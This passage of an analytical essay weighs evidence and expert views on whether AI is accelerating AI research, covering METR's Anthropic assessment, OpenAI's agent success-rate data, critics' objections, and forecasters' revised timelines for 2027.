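METR listed several reasons why it might have overstated the acceleration. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. The AECI consists mainly of tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

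If Anthropic's normal pace was really a fifth higher than its scores from those years suggest, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6, without any change in what the company did afterwards.

This may also explain why METR found a speedup of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR gave two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, so some of the later gain was catching up. Or rivals may have tuned their models more closely to benchmarks, so their scores overstate their progress and the comparison hides part of Anthropic's speedup. I think catching up explains at least part of the gap, because Anthropic's public models were still behind GPT-5 when the faster period began.

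METR also gave reasons why its figure might be too low. Some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months, which an average over the whole year would understate. Automating more of the research could speed it up again. The AECI has sometimes understated how quickly models were becoming useful in practice. Rodriguez gives METR's example of mathematics, where benchmark scores have not risen much faster even though AI has begun to help solve famous problems that had been open for decades.

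METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis, so readers are less able to check this conclusion than any of METR's others.

### The critics and their answers

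Rodriguez considers Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord reads the scores as showing progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

Based on the public figures, he could be right. A one-time jump in the middle of a year of evenly spaced scores raises the slope of the fitted line, in points per year, by 1.5 times the size of the jump. Using 15.5 points a year as the old pace, I calculate that removing the unusual part of Mythos Preview's estimated 8-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 lowers the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.5.

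METR's finding about compute is not conclusive, because training compute can grow in large steps even when its average growth rate over several years stays the same, and a year that contains a large step will look unusually fast. However, Brinsa reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not removed. This is a fair account of METR's reasoning, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts METR's judgement, because the better evidence is hidden. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on it and came away convinced. Rodriguez does not describe Tadepalli's calculation.

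Other readers changed their minds about how much AI was speeding up AI research. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, but after reading the assessment he said he had been seriously wrong. METR's central figures imply a multiplier of about 1.7, which is above his range. But if Ord's ratio of 1.4 is correct and AI's share is still 80%, the multiplier is 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range.

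Zvi was surprised that so many people were surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying that AI was speeding up their research. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, noted that AI companies can run their models with far more compute than the public can afford, so outsiders may underestimate how useful the models are even when they have access to them.

At the end of November, after Anthropic's shares had begun trading, Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Safety and security work would be exempt. Tech Trenches' post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides which work is exempt and that outsiders cannot confirm the delays. Readers of METR's assessment have much the same problem.

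Amodei calls the wait an experiment, but it is too short to have a visible effect on the trend. At METR's estimated pace, Anthropic gains a little over one point in 14 days. If a new model would have made research 10% more productive over that time, waiting would reduce that gain by about a tenth of a point.

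## How do observers read the same record differently?

People who disagree about whether AI is speeding up AI progress mostly accept the same numbers but give more weight to different ones. By late 2026 there were four main views. Some people think AI is already driving a large acceleration, and others think progress sped up mainly because of reasoning models and growing budgets. Some see no further speedup since 2024, and some think the available measures can't settle the question.

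### A large acceleration, driven by AI

Cotra called METR's assessment of Anthropic the most important news about AI risk in the past couple of years. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Zvi agrees that AI is driving the speedup. Amodei seems to share the concern, since ETV Bharat reports that he called in September for the industry to slow down to let safety measures catch up.

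Their best evidence is METR's finding, backed by Anthropic's own data, that the company's pace roughly doubled and that AI caused most of the increase. They worry most about what happens if the speedup compounds. Rodriguez describes a sequence in which two years' worth of progress takes one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. However long this continues, the steps after the first add up to no more than a year. Cotra similarly wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year.

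The sequence assumes that the same amount of progress always doubles the pace again. If each doubling instead needed one and a half times as much progress as the last, the later steps would take three years in total. METR has observed only one doubling, and AI was not its only cause, so nobody can say which sequence is more accurate.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's experience is the hardest evidence to explain on this view. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organisation. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January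 2025. But the company's compute had grown too, and OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than these figures did. People had stepped in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed.

OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, from March to October, the success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

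AI also began to contribute ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Researchers who handled later training still credited people with all the main ideas in both models.

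The effect on measured progress was small. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the ECI, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is only about 1.17 times Epoch AI's, and part of the difference may come from the choice of tests, because OpenAI's models score higher on its version than on the original. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that OpenAI published richer data than METR could and that its result encouraged people who doubt a runaway acceleration.

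A survey of OpenAI staff is consistent with the small figure. It asked 101 people in the company's research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff does as much as the full team without agents, the labour uplift is about 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.7. The compute answer implies an uplift of about 1.4 if labour and compute matter equally. Under the research model described earlier, uplifts of 1.4 to 1.7 would make overall progress 1.1 to 1.2 times as fast. The survey answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, and anyone who imagined falling back on older agents would have understated the total benefit. Still, the implied uplifts are far below the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported.

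Safety restrictions at OpenAI probably don't explain the difference. When the company restricted work on Astra in August, the number of chips running reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell 59% in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

### Steady progress since 2024

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues that AI does help its developers, but that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest. His *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) found that OpenAI's models could handle research tasks at the company up to about 15 minutes long before their success rate fell below 80%. July's results were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. In November, his *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* put the figure at 16 minutes after adjusting for unclear requests and faulty tools. Google's figure was about nine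 minutes, according to a similar chart it published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. That chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether the figure is rising.

OpenAI's claim that success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled seems to contradict this, but both can be true. Fitting METR's kind of S-curve to OpenAI's success rates, with each range of task lengths placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives these rough horizons:

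| Success rate | Task length, March 2026 | Task length, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because the curve of success rate against task length became flatter as agents got much better at long tasks but still failed about a fifth of short ones, perhaps for reasons unrelated to length, such as vague instructions. These estimates rest on only two success rates for each month, and the 80% horizons are well below the task lengths that OpenAI's rates cover.

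The success rate that matters depends on the question. An agent that succeeds half the time can save a great deal of work for a researcher who checks its results. But if an agent must complete ten steps in a row without help, an 80% chance of success at each step gives it only about an 11% chance of finishing. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against the idea that AI will soon do research by itself than against the idea that it already speeds people up.

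Naam also estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues are much less pessimistic, since their figures would need to rise by only about two thirds.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, had already objected to METR's measure. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), he thought it odd to judge a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and a model by the tasks it gets right half the time. He also ridiculed a forecast that, within 12 months, AI would do a reasonable job on most messy tasks longer than an hour. He was probably right about that, since nearly a year later agents at OpenAI were completing less than a quarter of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. But even if the measure is flawed, that would not show that progress has been steady.

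The best evidence for steady progress is Epoch AI's finding that the public frontier's scores rose in a straight line from September 2024 to September 2026. The jump in the record to about 174 in November and the acceleration at Anthropic are harder to reconcile with steady progress. Naam accepts that Anthropic sped up but thinks much of the gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't determine how much AI contributed.

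### Reasoning models and larger budgets

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* differs from Naam's account mainly in emphasis. It links the faster progress since 2024 to reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. The best evidence for this is that progress sped up well before coding agents arrived.

OpenAI's log-perplexity figures, which barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, give some independent support. But Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), reports Ord's suspicion that OpenAI's measurement method produced the chart's shape. OpenAI also admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

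Todd leaned towards this view in spring 2026, when he doubted that AI had caused Mythos Preview's jump. He listed several indicators that would show whether he was wrong, and two of them soon gave answers:

- He calculated that if Mythos Preview represented six months of progress in two, it should complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR's estimate was about three hours.
- He asked whether the next one or two big releases would beat the ECI trend. Claude Opus 4.7 fell back to the earlier trend on Anthropic's index, and Claude Fable 5 was close to Epoch AI's trend line.

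So events supported his caution until the autumn. But this view also led people to expect a slowdown that had not come by November. *METR Time Horizons*, the forum post that estimated tenfold yearly growth, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. Reasoning models also can't explain why Anthropic sped up in late 2025, because the company already had them.

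### Was Anthropic catching up?

Catching up could explain nearly half of Anthropic's measured speedup. In early 2024, Claude 3 Opus was level with GPT-4 at the front of the ECI. By September 2025, Anthropic's best model was three points behind GPT-5, and a year later it was back at the front. Anthropic lost about two points a year to the leader during METR's baseline period, then gained about three on the leader over the next year.

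If a point on Anthropic's index is about equal to a point on Epoch AI's, then without the lost ground Anthropic's old pace would have been about 17.5 points a year instead of 15.5. Without the regained ground, its recent pace would have been about 26.5 instead of 29.5. The ratio of the recent pace to the old one then falls from 1.9 to about 1.5, close to the 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers' models.

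This explanation works less well after June 2026, when Anthropic already held the public record. Anthropic's best public score rose from 162.5 to about 174 in the next five months, or about 27 points a year, though that rate is based on only two scores. OpenAI's best public score rose by about as much from the spring to November, so any speedup in late 2026 may not have been limited to Anthropic.

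### Public and unreleased models

Zvi argues that whether Anthropic's trend is a steeper line or the old line with one jump depends largely on models the public can't use.

If the old pace was 15.5 points a year and it doubled in October 2025, a model finished in April 2026 would be about 8 points above the old trend line, and one finished in October 2026 about 15 points above it. If Mythos Preview was instead a single jump of 8 points, the October model would still be 8 points above the line. The two explanations therefore predict almost the same score for April but scores more than 7 points apart for October.

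Anthropic's unreleased Models 2, 3 and 4 are the most useful for telling a jump from a continuing speedup, because they show whether the gains continued. Including them raised the estimated speedup only from 1.7 to 1.9, but they matter more than that small change suggests. A single fitted slope treats a jump as extra speed, so the earlier estimate could have been high because of a jump rather than a continuing speedup. However, Anthropic measured the models' scores itself, and a smaller jump combined with a moderate speedup could also fit, as in Ord's estimate of 1.4.

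### The case that the measures can't decide

Some people think the evidence is not yet enough to decide between these views. Noah Smith, who published Naam's September essay on his blog, thinks we will have to wait and see whether a runaway acceleration happens. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra also called for much more and better concrete evidence.

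They have a strong case on the size of AI's contribution, given how far METR's estimate moved with its assumptions and how much Anthropic redacted.

But the uncertainty differs by question. Public scores make a doubling at the public frontier in the first eight months of 2026 unlikely, while much of the uncertainty about Anthropic comes from what the company chooses to disclose, not from a lack of measurements.

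### Forecasts as a check

The AI Futures Project published its AI 2027 scenario in 2025, so its forecasts can be used to test which view has held up. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the group concluded after METR's report that, if METR was right, the AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario, which had put a comparable speedup in early 2027.

The scenario looks too fast on other measures. According to Naam, it implied that by July 2026 the best models would complete tasks of about 11 hours 80% of the time. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five ECI points double the time horizon, which would put GPT-6 Astra at about 11 hours in September. The scenario was therefore about two months early on benchmarks. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the 80% horizon in July was about 15 minutes, or one forty-fourth of the forecast.

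The last comparison is partly unfair. AI 2027 based its figures on METR's task lengths and warned that real work could be quite different. METR's lengths describe how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. But a tenth of 11 hours is 66 minutes, still about four times what Naam found. The scenario has therefore predicted the pace of AI research well, if METR is right, but has predicted poorly how reliably AI can do that research alone.

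### Who changed their minds

METR's report led several forecasters to expect faster progress. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected an AI able to take over AI research in about 2030 and now expects it in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had given only about a 4% chance that trends would accelerate as they did. The team now gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The team says many things influenced it, but METR's report most of all.

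Rodriguez reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a much smaller speedup, now says the report greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Buck Shlegeris estimates about a one-in-three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within the next year. Zvi quotes Todd, who had been cautious in spring, as extrapolating from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

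Zvi changed his view only a little. He puts the chance that an AI able to take over AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Naam was not persuaded, and calls it irresponsible for Anthropic to withhold the best evidence while claiming to be close to doubling its pace of progress.

These changes of mind are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Many trace back to the same report, and most of the people who changed their minds couldn't see the evidence METR found most convincing. OpenAI's November figures came out after most of them had spoken.

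### What each view predicts for 2027

The predictions below extend each view's trend. For example, if OpenAI's 80% horizon doubled every four months from October's 16 minutes, it would reach about three hours by the end of 2027, but at its recent pace it would still be under half an hour. Deliberate pauses would lower the scores under any view, and Anthropic has already postponed its next large training run.

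| View | Capability scores in 2027 | Research inside the companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI is driving a large acceleration | Anthropic gains at least 30 points a year, and the pace keeps rising | Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by about the middle of the year; OpenAI's 80% horizon reaches about three hours |
| Reasoning models and larger budgets explain most of it | The frontier gains 10 to 15 points a year, perhaps with a jump when Anthropic's 2026 spending on chips reaches its models | Companies with the most compute pull ahead, even if their rivals' staff have equally good AI tools |
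| Progress has been steady since 2024 | The frontier gains 14 to 16 points a year, and November's jump proves temporary | OpenAI's 80% horizon stays under half an hour, and people still direct nearly all research |
| The measures can't decide | Estimates of Anthropic's speedup still range from barely above 1 to nearly 3 | The range narrows only if companies publish their data on algorithmic efficiency and experiment compute |
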